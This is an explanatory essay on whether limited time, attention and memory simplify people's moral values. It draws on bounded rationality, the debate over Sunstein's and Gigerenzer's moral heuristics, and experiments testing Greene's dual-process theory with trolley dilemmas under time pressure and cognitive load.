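# Moral rules of thumb, limited attention and expert judgment: do limited minds have simpler values?

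## What would it mean for limited minds to have simple values?

People judge right and wrong with limited time, attention and memory, and many of their judgments look like applications of short rules such as "do not lie", "keep promises" and "do not hurt anyone". To study how these two facts are connected, psychologists hurry or distract people and record how their moral judgments change. Economists and cognitive scientists build formal models of decision-makers for whom thinking takes time and effort, and researchers who study expertise compare beginners with people who have judged thousands of cases. Much of this work bears on whether scarce mental resources make people's values simpler. A value here is something a person cares about for its own sake, such as honesty or other people's welfare.

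The argument for answering yes has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Minds have limited cognitive capacity, that is, limited time, attention, working memory and long-term storage.
2. Complex values cost more capacity to learn, store or apply than simple ones.
3. Minds economise on capacity.
4. So limited minds drift toward simple values.

The claim that limited minds have simpler values isn't specific to human beings, but people are the best-studied limited agents that have values, so they are the natural place to test it. Other arguments also rely on this claim. In *Value systematization*, an essay on how the values of AI systems might change, Richard Ngo (2023) expects such systems to need simplicity less than people do, because human brains are more constrained in size and data than artificial neural networks. His inference assumes that these constraints push people toward simplicity.

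"Capacity", "simple" and "values" each have several meanings, so a reader can easily accept all three premises in one sense and then draw the conclusion in another.

### Bounded rationality

The standard picture of a rational but limited agent comes from Herbert Simon. Economists of the 1950s assumed that a decision-maker knows every option, ranks all possible outcomes on one scale and computes which option does best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon saw no evidence that people do, or could do, these computations in any complex situation. He proposed to model agents with the information and computing power that organisms actually have, an approach he named bounded rationality. This approach treats an agent's mental limits as fixed conditions of its problem, like an animal's top speed, which limits where it can get to.

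In one of Simon's examples, a person selling a house decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes the first offer of at least that much, without working out the odds of a better one. Simon later called this satisficing. The seller's threshold rises when good offers are easy to find and falls when they are rare. Simon also used the example of chess. He roughly estimated that, in two middle-game positions, eight moves by each side allow about $10^{24}$ legal continuations. A player who looks for a move that leads to a clearly won position, and then checks the opponent's replies, has to examine fewer than 100.

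The chess player has greatly simplified her search, but she still wants to win. This suggests that a mind can simplify its thinking a great deal without changing its values.

Simon's limited agent also has more than one value. A person choosing between two jobs may care about salary, climate, pleasant work and prestige. These have no common denominator, and the agent lacks the knowledge to weigh them on a single scale. So it sets a minimum for each and accepts a job that meets them all. In symbols, an option is good enough if $V_i \ge k_i$ for every value $i$, where $V_i$ is how well the option does on that value and $k_i$ is the minimum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes a later theory of Reinhard Selten's with the same structure, in which people pursue several incomparable goals and adjust the target for each. In both models the values stay plural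 because the agent is limited, which is awkward for anyone who takes "simple values" to mean "few values".

### Which resource runs short

A person making a judgment has limited time, attention and working memory (the small amount of information a person can hold and manipulate at once). A paramedic with ten seconds to decide cannot go through a dozen considerations, however well she has learned them. Limits on long-term storage and experience restrict what a person brings to the judgment. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) estimates that a person has under a million hours (about 114 years) of experience to learn from.

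Saving one of these resources often means using more of another. Griffiths gives the example of Rubik's cube, where finding the shortest solution from every starting position would take a gigantic lookup table. The methods people use fit in a booklet but take more moves. Moral judgment involves a similar trade-off. Someone short of time would do better to memorise verdicts for a great many cases, while someone short of memory would do better to keep one principle and work out each case from it. We therefore learn very little from the claim that limited minds simplify until we know which resource is short.

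### Three kinds of simplicity

A value or rule is *easy to apply* if reaching a verdict with it takes few cues and few steps. A cue is a piece of information about a case that a judgment may take into account, such as whether the harm was intended or how many people it affected. Moral heuristics are easy to apply by definition, because they are quick rules of thumb that use little of the available information.

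A value or rule can be *short to state*, meaning that a brief description covers all its verdicts. How brief the description can be depends on the concepts a person already has. Ngo makes this point about values generally, remarking that "doing what God wants" would be a bizarre value for someone who doesn't believe in gods. Similarly, "never lie" is a complete description only for people who already know what counts as a lie, and they may disagree about white lies, misleading silences and bluffing at cards.

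Finally, a person's values can be *unified*, when many concerns derive from one or a few ultimate values.

An ordinary moral rule can have some of these properties without the others. "Never lie" is short to state, and it is easy to apply because it depends on only one cue. But it doesn't unify a person's concerns, since someone who lives by it probably also has rules about promises, theft, loyalty and cruelty.

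"Maximise welfare" is short to state and as unified as values get. Applying it directly takes far too much computation, because the agent would have to trace the consequences of every option for everyone it affects. Ngo grants this and adds that utilitarians, who hold that welfare is what ultimately matters, spread the work over many decisions. They work out once that honesty usually has better consequences and then default to honesty. He also points out that lists of separate rules take continuing work to apply, because the rules clash and their holders have no procedure for deciding which one wins. Ten rules make 45 pairs, any of which might conflict. A strict ranking of the ten would settle every clash with little work, but few people believe that promise-keeping always beats kindness or always loses to it. If the answer depends on the size of the promise and the depth of the hurt, the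 list needs many more conditions.

An experienced nurse can sense when to tell a patient bad news. She notices that his daughter has just left, that he has asked the same question twice, and that he is in less pain than he was this morning, so she sits down and tells him. She judges quickly, but a full description of what she would decide in each case would be very long, if anyone could write it. Years of practice may have taught her to take in many cues at once, so her speed doesn't show that she uses only a few. Her judgments might all serve one ultimate value, the good of the patient, or several that she has never tried to reconcile.

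Whether complex values need more capacity therefore depends on the kind of complexity and what the mind is short of. A mind short of time does better with values that are quick to apply, and the nurse's long pattern is about as quick to apply as "never lie". A mind short of storage or experience does better with values that are short to state, so "maximise welfare" suits it better than the nurse's pattern. No shortage on the list straightforwardly favours unified values. Unifying values saves storage but adds work at the moment of decision, and it may take knowledge that a limited mind lacks, as Simon's job-seeker shows.

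### Values, methods and verdicts

A person in a hurry may make a judgment that doesn't match what she cares about. Suppose she snaps at a child for breaking a cup and, a minute later, regrets having ignored that it was an accident. Her judgment left out a fact that matters to her, but her values have not changed. Much of the evidence on limited minds concerns single judgments and acts, so drawing conclusions about values from it requires a further step.

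The clearest formal statement of the gap comes from Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*. To be resource-rational is to make the best use of limited mental resources, counting the cost of thinking. For a single decision, Lieder and Griffiths define the best heuristic $h^*$, out of all those a given brain can execute, roughly as

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \; \big( E[u(\text{result})] - E[\text{cost}(t_h, \rho, \lambda)] \big)$$

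Here $u$ is the utility function, which measures how good the result is by the person's own standards. The cost depends on the time $t_h$ that the heuristic takes, the mental resources $\rho$ that it ties up, and the value $\lambda$ of those resources for other uses. Suppose that careful weighing of a moral problem yields a result worth 10 on average at a cost of 4, while a rule of thumb yields 8 at a cost of 1. The rule is better, with a net value of 7 rather than 6. If both costs are halved, careful weighing is better, with a net value of 8 rather than 7.5. The person then switches methods, and may reach a different verdict, even though $u$ has not changed.

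Scarcity in this model affects $h$ but not $u$. It can produce many simple methods. Lieder and Griffiths add that using a different heuristic for every situation would be too demanding, partly because the mind would have to choose among them, so a limited person can be expected to reuse a modest number of rules. None of this makes the person's values simple. A defender of the argument can fairly reply that the model assumes $u$ is fixed and so cannot show that scarcity leaves real values unchanged. But the defender must still explain how simplified methods lead to simplified values, and the three premises do not include such an explanation.

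An example from Simon's early fieldwork shows what such an account might look like. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, he recalled studying Milwaukee's public playgrounds in 1934–35, which the school board and the public works department ran jointly. The heads of the two agencies appeared to agree on the purpose of the recreation programme, yet they constantly quarrelled over how to divide money between maintaining the grounds and supervising the play. Neither could calculate how much good an extra dollar would do in either place, so each relied on a more tangible goal. The works administrator saw a playground as a green space in a grey city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children played under adult guidance. Simon called this subgoal identification and found the same thing in individuals. So far, the example is about methods, because both men could still have named the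 shared purpose. Limited capacity would have changed a value if, after twenty years, one of them had come to care about the lawns for their own sake, but Simon's account does not go that far.

From the outside, someone who values honesty in itself is hard to tell apart from someone who values welfare and has found that a flat rule against lying serves it well. Both refuse to lie, and they behave identically for years. Their behavior differs only when a lie would plainly do good and the second person has time to notice.

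### The trolley cases

Researchers who study moral judgment have relied heavily on two imaginary emergencies that the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson devised. In the switch case, as Greene describes it in *Moral Dilemmas and the "Trolley Problem"*, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and you can divert it onto another track, where it will kill one person instead. Most people say that this is permissible. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people think that pushing him would be wrong, according to a New Statesman column (2025). Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, asks why the verdicts should differ when each act trades one life for five, and philosophers still disagree about the answer.

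In these cases, a *utilitarian judgment* favours the act with the best total outcome, even if it harms someone, such as diverting the trolley or pushing the man. A *deontological judgment* follows duties, rights or prohibitions, even if the outcome is worse, such as leaving the man alone. The labels apply to verdicts, so someone who would divert the trolley has given a utilitarian judgment even if they have no sympathy for utilitarianism as a theory.

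Neither kind of verdict in these cases is clearly the simple one, because "do not kill" and "five is more than one" each need only one cue. Either rule, held consistently, gives the same answer about diverting the trolley as about pushing the man. Most people would divert the trolley but not push the man, and this pattern takes longer to state than either rule because any description of it has to distinguish the switch from the push. The pattern is also widespread. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants* compared three such dilemmas and found that people in every country ranked them in the same order of acceptability, although the level of acceptance varied considerably between countries. The study attributes the shared order to basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms. If that is right, limited human cognition ordinarily produces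 the more complicated pattern in these cases.

### Evidence for and against the premises

Human mental capacity is clearly limited, but we need evidence that the limit affects the moral judgments we are interested in. Some tasks, such as adding five and one, are too easy for it to matter. If people give the same verdict in five seconds as in two minutes, lack of time was not shaping that verdict. Researchers usually test for an effect by giving people less time or by imposing a cognitive load. A cognitive load is a second task, such as remembering a string of digits, that uses up attention or working memory during the judgment.

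The premise that complexity burdens limited minds has two parts, which correspond to different senses of simplicity. If verdicts that draw on more cues come more slowly, or lose some of those cues under mental load, then complex values are harder to apply. If people given equal practice learn and remember short patterns of verdicts better than long ones, then complex values are harder to learn and store. Experts who handle long patterns quickly, with attention to spare, would be evidence against the first claim but not the second, because their fluency took years to acquire.

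Whether minds economise, and whether they use simple rules for that reason, is more disputed. Shah and Oppenheimer (2008), in *Heuristics Made Easy*, hold that heuristics primarily serve to reduce effort. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, review cases in which using less information, computation and time makes judgments more accurate. If a simple rule is more accurate anyway, a mind with capacity to spare would also have reason to use it, so people's use of the rule wouldn't show that they have limited capacity. This argument applies only partly to morality, because measuring accuracy requires a right answer, and people seldom agree on the right answer to a moral question. Researchers can separate the two explanations by varying people's capacity while holding the case fixed. If people drop a rule as soon as they have time to think, they were probably using it to save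 effort, but if they keep it when time is plentiful and the stakes are high, it needs some other explanation.

The conclusion needs another kind of evidence, because it concerns what people care about after the pressure has gone. An experimenter can ask people who judged in haste to judge again at leisure. If they take back the hasty verdict, the haste affected their judgment but not their values. If they stand by it, the verdict may have matched their values all along, and only a record of what they cared about beforehand could show that the pressure had changed those values. A study of drift in values would have to follow the same people for years and compare those who had little time to think with those who had plenty. It would also have to ask about cases in which a rule conflicts with its original purpose, because a person who values the rule for itself will answer these differently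 from one who merely finds it useful.

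## Do people judge right and wrong by rules of thumb?

Hurry can push people toward simple moral rules only if they are able to judge by such rules. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2005 that people do this constantly, whether or not they are in a hurry. His article, *Moral Heuristics*, appeared with short commentaries by psychologists, philosophers and lawyers, some of whom doubted that anyone can reliably tell a moral shortcut from a sincere moral principle.

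Sunstein borrowed the idea of a heuristic from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who studied how people judge probabilities. People often judge how likely a flood is by how easily floods come to mind. This is a reasonable guide, because common events tend to be easy to remember, but it makes a disaster from last week's news seem more likely than it is. Kahneman and Shane Frederick later called this attribute substitution, in which a person answers an easier question in place of a hard one. Sunstein thinks people do the same when they judge what morality requires. In his view, they rely on rules that give good verdicts in a range of ordinary cases, and then apply them to cases where the reason for the rule is missing.

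### Three rules that misfire

One of Sunstein's rules is that harmful acts are worse than harmful omissions. This rule is usually right. A murderer wants his victim dead and generally makes sure of it, while a bystander who doesn't help a drowning swimmer may wish him no harm. Sunstein thinks the rule fails for vaccination, where many parents worry more about the risk from the vaccine than the risk from the disease, and so leave their children in greater danger.

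Another rule is to punish betrayals of trust and never reward them. A family robbed by its babysitter loses both its money and its confidence in babysitters, so it makes sense to judge her more harshly than a burglar. But people seem to extend the rule to equipment. Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff asked people to choose between two equally priced cars. In serious accidents, drivers of the first car had a 2% chance of dying from the impact. Drivers of the second had a 1% chance, plus a 0.01% chance that the airbag itself would kill them. Over two-thirds chose the first car, preferring about 200 deaths in 10,000 serious accidents to about 101. When no betrayal was involved, people picked a 1.01% risk over a 2% risk, so confusion about the arithmetic doesn't explain the choice.

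Sunstein is vaguest about where his third rule, "do not tamper with nature", works. Suspicion of new interventions has presumably saved some people from untested remedies, but he says only that it isn't clear the version about human reproduction works well. He says more about the rule's failures, citing findings that people overestimate the cancer risk from pesticides, underestimate the risk from natural carcinogens, and prefer natural water to processed water when the two are chemically identical.

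The airbag result is the most convincing of these, because hardly anyone thinks it is better to double their risk of dying. But Sunstein concedes that people choosing a car for themselves may be expressing a taste rather than making a moral judgment. The preference for natural water looks more like a mistaken belief about safety than a moral error.

Sunstein doesn't want people to drop their rules. People who judge each lie separately will often decide that a convenient one is justified, so a flat rule against lying may lead to fewer mistakes, even though it is wrong when a lie would save a life. He complains that people treat such rules as truths that hold everywhere, and think anyone who makes an exception is obtuse or monstrous.

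### Rules that fit their surroundings

Gigerenzer (2010), in *Moral Satisficing*, also holds that people rely on simple rules in moral matters, but he rejects the idea that fuller calculation is the standard by which to judge them. One of his examples is a rule called "take the best". Suppose that a person wants to know which of two German cities has more inhabitants. She would proceed as follows:

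1. Start with the cue that most reliably points to the larger city, such as being the national capital.
2. Check whether the cue separates the two cities, meaning that one has it and the other doesn't.
3. If it does, pick the city that has it and stop. If it doesn't, go to the next most reliable cue and repeat.

Neither Leipzig nor Heidelberg is the capital, so she moves on to the next cue, which might be whether the city has a football team in the top league. Leipzig has one and Heidelberg doesn't, so she correctly answers "Leipzig" without considering universities or railway stations. With the same rule, she would wrongly answer that Leverkusen is larger than Bonn. Bonn's university can't make up for its lack of a top-league team, because the rule never adds cues together.

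Gigerenzer reports that in many situations take the best predicts more accurately than multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the cues, since a more complex method can suffer more from errors in its estimates. It is easy to build a moral version. To decide which of two people behaved worse, ask whether only one of them meant harm, and if that doesn't separate them, ask whether only one of them broke a promise. But the order of the cues is a problem. For cities, the reliability of a cue is

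$$v = \frac{R}{R + W}$$

where $R$ and $W$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers it gives among the pairs it separates. Nobody can count $R$ and $W$ for "meant harm", because moral cases seldom have agreed right answers.

Gigerenzer bases his case about morality on other rules, which help people coordinate, such as dividing things equally. Suppose parents split their attention equally every day among the children living at home, and each child leaves at 18. With two children born three years apart, each receives the equivalent of 10.5 years of undivided attention. With three children at the same spacing, the eldest and youngest receive 8.5 years each and the middle child receives 7, because she never has the parents to herself. The same rule therefore produces a fair result in the first family but not in the second.

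Other rules can lead to both good and bad conduct. A person who does what most of his peers do will give to charity in one group and discriminate against a minority in another. A person who follows "tit-for-tat" begins kindly and then copies whatever the other person did last. Two spouses who both follow it can live in harmony for decades, but a wife who follows it with a husband who is always nasty will soon be nasty too. Her character only partly explains her conduct, because it also depends on how her husband treats her.

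A utilitarian might agree that nobody can calculate all the consequences but say we should get as close as we can. Gigerenzer replies with the economists' theory of the second best, which says that when one condition for the best outcome can't be met, meeting more of the remaining conditions doesn't necessarily improve matters. This is a good reason not to assume that more calculation always helps, but it doesn't show that more calculation usually hurts. For example, it is normally sensible for a doctor to check one more side effect before prescribing.

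### Organ donors and car insurance

Gigerenzer's main example is organ donation. In the 2003 figures he uses, about 28% of Americans and 12% of Germans had signed up as donors, while 99.9% of the French and Austrians were potential donors. Austrian law treated everyone as a donor unless they opted out, while German law required people to opt in. This probably explains the gap between the two countries better than a difference in generosity does. Gigerenzer suggests that most people in both countries follow the rule "if there is a default, do nothing about it".

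Some of them may have followed no rule, since a person who has never thought about organ donation also keeps the default. An online experiment by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein avoided this problem by asking Americans to imagine that they had moved to a new state and had to confirm or change their donor status. More than 80% ended up as donors when that was the default, and about half as many did when it wasn't, although changing the answer took no effort.

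People's stated attitudes vary much less than these numbers do. In a survey, 69% of Danes and 81% of Swedes said they would be willing to donate an organ after death, but about 4% of Danes and 86% of Swedes were potential donors. We would be badly wrong if we used the registers to judge how much Danes care about strangers who need a kidney.

People also follow the default rule in choices that nobody considers moral. Drivers in Pennsylvania and New Jersey could choose between an expensive insurance policy with a full right to sue and a cheaper one with a restricted right. The expensive policy was the default in Pennsylvania, where 79% of drivers bought it, but only 30% bought it in New Jersey, where the cheaper one was the default. Gigerenzer avoids the term "moral heuristics" because he thinks that the same rules guide moral and non-moral conduct, and that cultures differ in which matters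 they count as moral.

Many people care about "Do not betray trust" for its own sake, whereas leaving defaults alone is, for almost everyone, just a way of getting through life. Ulrike Hahn, John-Mark Frost and Greg Maio, in their commentary on Sunstein, would reserve the word "heuristic" for mental processes and not apply it to moral statements like the one about trust. They point out that every legal rule eventually gives an unwanted result in some case, and that lawyers respond by adding exceptions, and then exceptions to those. So we can't conclude that a moral rule is a shortcut just because it sometimes gives the wrong result.

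### Shortcut or principle?

Someone who guesses a city's size from its football team obviously wants to know the size, and the team is only a clue. The legal scholar Barbara Fried points out that means and ends are much harder to tell apart in morality. A person who says that a company should never knowingly sell a product that will kill ten people may be using a rule of thumb that serves some further aim, such as saving lives, or she may believe in the rule for its own sake.

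Sunstein's discussion of pollution permits shows how hard this is to settle. We don't let people pay for permission to commit assault, and he thinks critics of permits have wrongly extended this sensible rule to pollution, some of which is an unavoidable by-product of useful activity. One critic, the philosopher Michael Sandel, argued that selling the right to pollute removes the stigma that pollution deserves. Sunstein thinks Sandel has fallen for a heuristic, but Sandel had considered the question and published his reasons. Even if Sandel is mistaken, the mistake may not come from a heuristic, since people can also be wrong about principles they have thought about at length.

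Sunstein tries to identify moral errors without relying on a controversial moral theory, assuming only that consequences matter, other things being equal. Matthew Adler, another legal scholar, replies that this assumption is too weak. Someone can agree that consequences matter and still hold that they never outweigh a betrayal. To call her judgment an error, Sunstein needs the stronger claim that consequences sometimes do outweigh a betrayal, which she denies. The psychologist Jonathan Baron is willing to use utilitarianism as the standard, whether or not most people accept it. This gives a clear test for errors, but we can't use it to find out what people value, because it counts any principle that lowers total welfare as a bias, even one that someone holds after careful thought.

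Perhaps we should count as principles whatever people still endorse after reflection. Fried reads Sunstein as requiring a principle to cohere with everything else the person believes, which she thinks is too strict. The public will spend millions to rescue a child who has fallen down a well, but would refuse to spend a tenth as much on safety measures that would save 100 lives. This would be a plain mistake if people cared only about the number of lives saved. But they may also care about not standing by while a particular child dies, and the two concerns conflict. Fried adds that requiring coherence favours welfarism, the view that only welfare ultimately matters, because welfarists measure everything on one scale.

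Her objection bears on whether people have simple values. A person with several conflicting values will fail a strict coherence test, and a researcher who relies on the test will classify some of those values as shortcuts. If the researcher then concludes that people have only a few real values, the test will have produced that conclusion.

Fried prefers a looser test, under which a rule is a principle if a person still holds it as an end in itself after examining it hard alongside her other principles. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt gives a reason to doubt that people examine their rules in this way. He interviewed several hundred people about violations of taboos, such as safe, consensual sex between an adult brother and sister. Nobody told him that they had been wrong to condemn it, given that no child could result. They usually searched for another reason to condemn it. Haidt takes this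 to show that people often use moral reasoning to defend the intuitions it is supposed to check. But people who valued the taboo for itself but struggled to say so would have answered in much the same way.

The origin of a rule doesn't settle the matter either. Ilana Ritov, a psychologist who also commented on Sunstein, argued that moral rules may begin as automatic emotional reactions but that people may maintain them deliberately. A young doctor might refuse to give a lethal injection because the thought horrifies her. Twenty years later, after hearing the arguments and watching patients die slowly, she still refuses as quickly as before, but she now has a considered view.

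Some cases are clearer. Suppose two companies each have ten million customers. One knows its product will kill ten of them, and the other knows its product carries a one-in-a-million risk of death. Each should expect ten deaths. Sunstein predicted, without collecting data, that people would punish the first company more severely. Fried agrees that most people would see the difference in punishment as a mistake once they noticed that the conduct was identical. A verdict is very probably a shortcut if it depends on wording and the person takes it back when she sees this.

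Evidence about which cues people ignore is harder to interpret. Baron and Ritov asked people to set penalties for companies whose vaccines or birth control pills had caused harm. In one case, a higher penalty would lead the company to make safer products. In the other, it would make the company more likely to abandon the product and leave less safe ones on the market. Most people, including a group of judges, set the same penalty in both cases, and Sunstein infers that they were punishing in proportion to their outrage. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson suggests instead that people know a court's job is to decide what this defendant deserves, and that legislatures and agencies are better placed to deal with wider effects. If so, they ignored the cue because of their role, not to save effort. However, a similar study about hazardous waste included legislators, and most participants still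 set the same penalty whatever its effects, so Anderson's explanation is probably incomplete.

### Many simple rules

Sunstein replied to his critics that good moral agents revise their rules. If so, a misfiring rule may be only a stage in someone's thinking, and a single verdict is weak evidence of what she would endorse later. (When people do in fact go beyond a rule is a separate, empirical question.)

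Psychologists Karen Bartsch and Jennifer Cole Wright think moral development may depend more on better intuitions than on better rules. They argue that "always keep your promises" applies regardless of circumstances, just as "do not tamper with nature" does, so replacing heuristics with principles would lead to the same trouble. Beginners at chess learn to trade pieces when they capture more than they lose, and strong players come to see good moves without consulting the rule. Bartsch and Wright suggest that a morally mature person may similarly see what matters in a situation. If so, moral maturity would resemble an experienced nurse's sense of when to give a patient bad news. Bartsch and Wright present their idea as a hypothesis to test and give no direct evidence that morality develops like chess.

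Even if most everyday judgments come from simple rules, there may be a great many rules. Rachlinski (2008), in *Heuristics, Biases, and Philosophy*, observes that Kahneman and Tversky looked for a few general habits of mind, while Sunstein's heuristics are highly specific and he "seems, at times, to be inventing new heuristics". Rachlinski considers this specificity an improvement, because people don't all think in the same way about every problem. But it also makes the list of rules longer. Sunstein has separate rules for causing death knowingly, paying to do wrong, betraying trust, tampering with nature and harming by action, and calls his list illustrative. Gigerenzer describes four rules and says that nobody has anything near a complete list.

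Someone who judges by all these rules needs only a cue or two in each case, but the rules can clash. If a doctor turns off a dying patient's ventilator, they may excuse him by the rule about omissions but condemn him by the rule about trust if he had promised to keep her alive. Even if people judge most cases by such rules, the debate doesn't settle whether they care about everything the rules protect or only about one further good.

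## What do hurry and distraction do to judgments about sacrificing one to save many?

If a moral rule such as "do not kill" is partly a shortcut, people should rely on it more when they are short of time or attention. The psychologist Joshua Greene's theory predicts this for emergencies like the switch and footbridge cases, where one death would prevent several. For nearly two decades, researchers have tested the theory on thousands of people by hurrying them, distracting them, tiring them or telling them to think harder.

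### Greene's dual-process theory

Greene's dual-process theory explains moral judgments by two kinds of mental process, one quick, effortless and unconscious, and the other slow, effortful and conscious. Greene holds that automatic emotional responses drive typically deontological judgments, such as disapproving of killing one person to save several, and that controlled thinking drives typically utilitarian judgments, such as approving of that killing.

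For the footbridge case, the theory works roughly like this:

1. The thought of pushing a man to his death causes an immediate emotional reaction against doing it.
2. If the person has enough time and attention, she compares one death with five.
3. She approves of pushing only if this comparison overcomes her first reaction, which seldom happens.

The thought of pulling a lever causes a much weaker reaction, so in the switch case the comparison usually wins.

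If she has to remember a string of digits while she judges, she will still have the emotional reaction but may never make the comparison. The theory therefore predicts that people will give fewer utilitarian judgments when they are less able to deliberate, and more when they deliberate more. Greene and his colleagues recommend testing this on "high-conflict personal" dilemmas, such as the footbridge case. In these, the agent seriously harms a particular person by some means other than diverting an existing threat, and people disagree substantially about whether that is acceptable.

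Other theories make different predictions. If Haidt is right that people mostly use moral reasoning to defend intuitions they already have, interfering with their reasoning should change few verdicts. Burcu Gürçay and Jonathan Baron think the harm to the one and the benefit to the many both come to mind at the start and compete. On their view, there is no general reason why hurry should favour either.

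### Four ways to interfere with thinking

Researchers have mostly used four methods. One is to add cognitive load with a task such as remembering a pattern of dots or counting the prime numbers in a list read aloud. Another is to control response time by making participants answer before a deadline or wait before answering.

A third method is to tell people how to think. Experimenters ask some participants to consider the case carefully and others to give the first answer that comes to mind. They may also try to put people in a reflective mood with a prime, a task meant to influence how they approach the next one. A common prime is the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, though many people say 10. In *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*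 (2012), Paxton, Ungar and Greene found that people gave more utilitarian answers if they took this test first. Later researchers have had trouble repeating the result.

The fourth method, ego depletion, tires people before they judge. It assumes that effortful thinking draws on a limited supply of mental energy. Psychologists now doubt this, and when 23 laboratories tested it together in 2016, they found almost no effect. Researchers also use the label for very different experiences, including 53 hours without sleep, stressful tests and high-intensity cycling. If a sleepless person judges differently, she may do so because she is anxious or irritable, so these studies are weak evidence about limited capacity itself.

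### Slower answers, unchanged verdicts

Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2008) ran the best-known load experiment, reported in *Cognitive load selectively interferes with utilitarian moral judgment*. They gave 82 students dilemmas like the footbridge case, shown on a screen one character at a time. In the load condition, digits scrolled past beneath the text, and the students had to press a key whenever they saw a 5.

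The digits slowed utilitarian judgments by about 0.75 seconds on average but did not affect the speed of deontological ones or how many judgments of each kind the students gave. "Interferes" in the title therefore refers only to speed. Greene and colleagues had predicted slower utilitarian judgments, fewer of them, or both, so the slowing alone matched their prediction.

The experiment gives much less support to the view that distraction changes moral verdicts. The students had no deadline, so they may have made up for the distraction by taking longer and reached the same verdicts they would have reached without it.

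Baron and several colleagues doubt that we can learn much about the two processes from response times. They found that people are slow to give an answer that is rare for that dilemma. Few people approve of pushing the man in the footbridge case, so those who do are slow, but when a dilemma divides people evenly, approving takes no longer than disapproving. Baron and Gürçay later combined 26 experiments and found that response time did not reliably predict which kind of judgment a person gave. The rarity of utilitarian answers doesn't explain why the digits slowed only those answers, but researchers have found that effect hard to repeat too.

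### Deadlines

Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and moral judgment*, did find that hurry changed verdicts, in the way Greene's theory predicts. In their first experiment, 67 people had either a short or a long time to answer. In the second, 80 people were told either to answer swiftly or to deliberate thoroughly. In both experiments, the faster group gave more deontological answers to dilemmas in which someone has to manhandle an innocent person and use his death to save others. The groups did not differ in this way on impersonal dilemmas, such as the switch case.

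The samples were small, however, and a larger experiment gave a different result. Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, tested 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. About half had to answer each dilemma within 35 seconds, while the others had to wait 35 seconds before answering. The dilemmas included the switch and footbridge cases, a hospital case in which a watchman can redirect deadly fumes from a room with three patients to a room with one, and a lifeboat case in which throwing an injured passenger overboard would save everyone else.

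| Dilemma | Called the act right, under time pressure | Called the act right, after a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 66% | 59% |
| Footbridge | 25% | 15% |
| Hospital fumes | 59% | 55% |
| Lifeboat | 46% | 51% |
| Average of all four | 48.6% | 45.3% |

The difference in the average could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). The clearest difference in any single case goes against Greene's theory, because hurried people were more willing to approve of pushing the man. Judgments moved in the direction he predicts only in the lifeboat case.

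An experiment of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.17 standard deviations. By the same calculation, Suter and Hertwig's first experiment had that chance only if the difference was about four times as large. Small experiments can detect large effects, but when one finds an effect that larger experiments don't, the small experiment's result is more likely to be wrong.

The deadline may have interfered with reading more than with thinking. The footbridge text is about 120 words long and takes most adults around half a minute to read. Tinghög and colleagues checked that time pressure makes people more intuitive, but they used a different task, in a separate session, with a seven-second limit. If people had run out of time and guessed, their answers would have moved towards 50%. Guessing could explain the footbridge result but not the switch result, which moved further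 from 50%.

Tinghög and colleagues also tested 311 Swedish students under load or depletion. All watched a silent video, and the load group had to ignore words that appeared on the screen. In the second round, the load group also had to remember numbers such as 7584930, while the others remembered numbers such as 112. The load group gave utilitarian answers 46.0% of the time and the control group 50.7%, a difference that could again be due to chance. Only the hospital dilemma showed a clear difference, with approval falling from 80% to 69%. This is hard to explain with Greene's theory, because redirecting fumes involves no physical contact and should cause little emotion to overcome.

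### Do distracted people overlook the five?

Someone who refuses to sacrifice one person to save five may have ignored the five, or she may have considered them and refused anyway. She has used less information only if she ignored them. Białek and De Neys (2017), in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, found a way to tell these cases apart by writing two versions of each of four dilemmas. In one version, participants could sacrifice a few people to save more. In the other, they could sacrifice more people to save a few, which is wrong on both deontological and utilitarian grounds. A person who ignores the numbers should feel equally sure about refusing in both versions.

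In the first study, half the participants had to remember five dots scattered over a grid (heavy load), and the others four dots in a row (light load). People who refused to sacrifice the few were 0.66 points less confident, on a seven-point scale, than when they refused to sacrifice the many. The drop was about the same under heavy load as under light load. Only about 50 people in this analysis had refused, so the study could have missed a moderate effect of load, but Białek and De Neys found the same pattern in two further studies. They conclude that people have a quick utilitarian intuition as well as a deontological one.

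The verdicts depended on how the question was worded. When Białek and De Neys asked "Would you pull the lever?", fewer people under heavy load said yes, as Greene would expect. When they asked other participants whether pulling it was morally acceptable, slightly more people under heavy load said yes, though that increase could be due to chance. So load may have made people less willing to pull the lever without making them see it as less acceptable.

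In a 2019 experiment, Bence Bago and De Neys looked more directly for the quick utilitarian intuition. Participants gave the first answer that came to mind, then answered again after thinking it over. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) reports that about 74% of the pairs of answers were utilitarian both times and 10% were deontological both times. In 11%, the answer changed from deontological to utilitarian, which is the sequence that Greene's theory describes. About seven in eight of the final utilitarian answers therefore followed a first answer that was also utilitarian.

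Bastien Trémolière and Jean-François Bonnefon varied the number of lives at stake. When killing one person would save five, people under heavy load approved less often than people under light load. When it would save 500, load made no difference. People under heavy load evidently still noticed how many lives were at stake, since the number affected their verdicts more than those of people under light load, who approved about as often whether it was five or 500.

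*Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (2025), by psychologists at Wuhan University, used the same four dilemmas, dots and "Would you?" question as Białek and De Neys's first study, but found the opposite in an analysis of 97 Chinese students. Students under heavy load chose the sacrifice 71% of the time, compared with 57% under light load.

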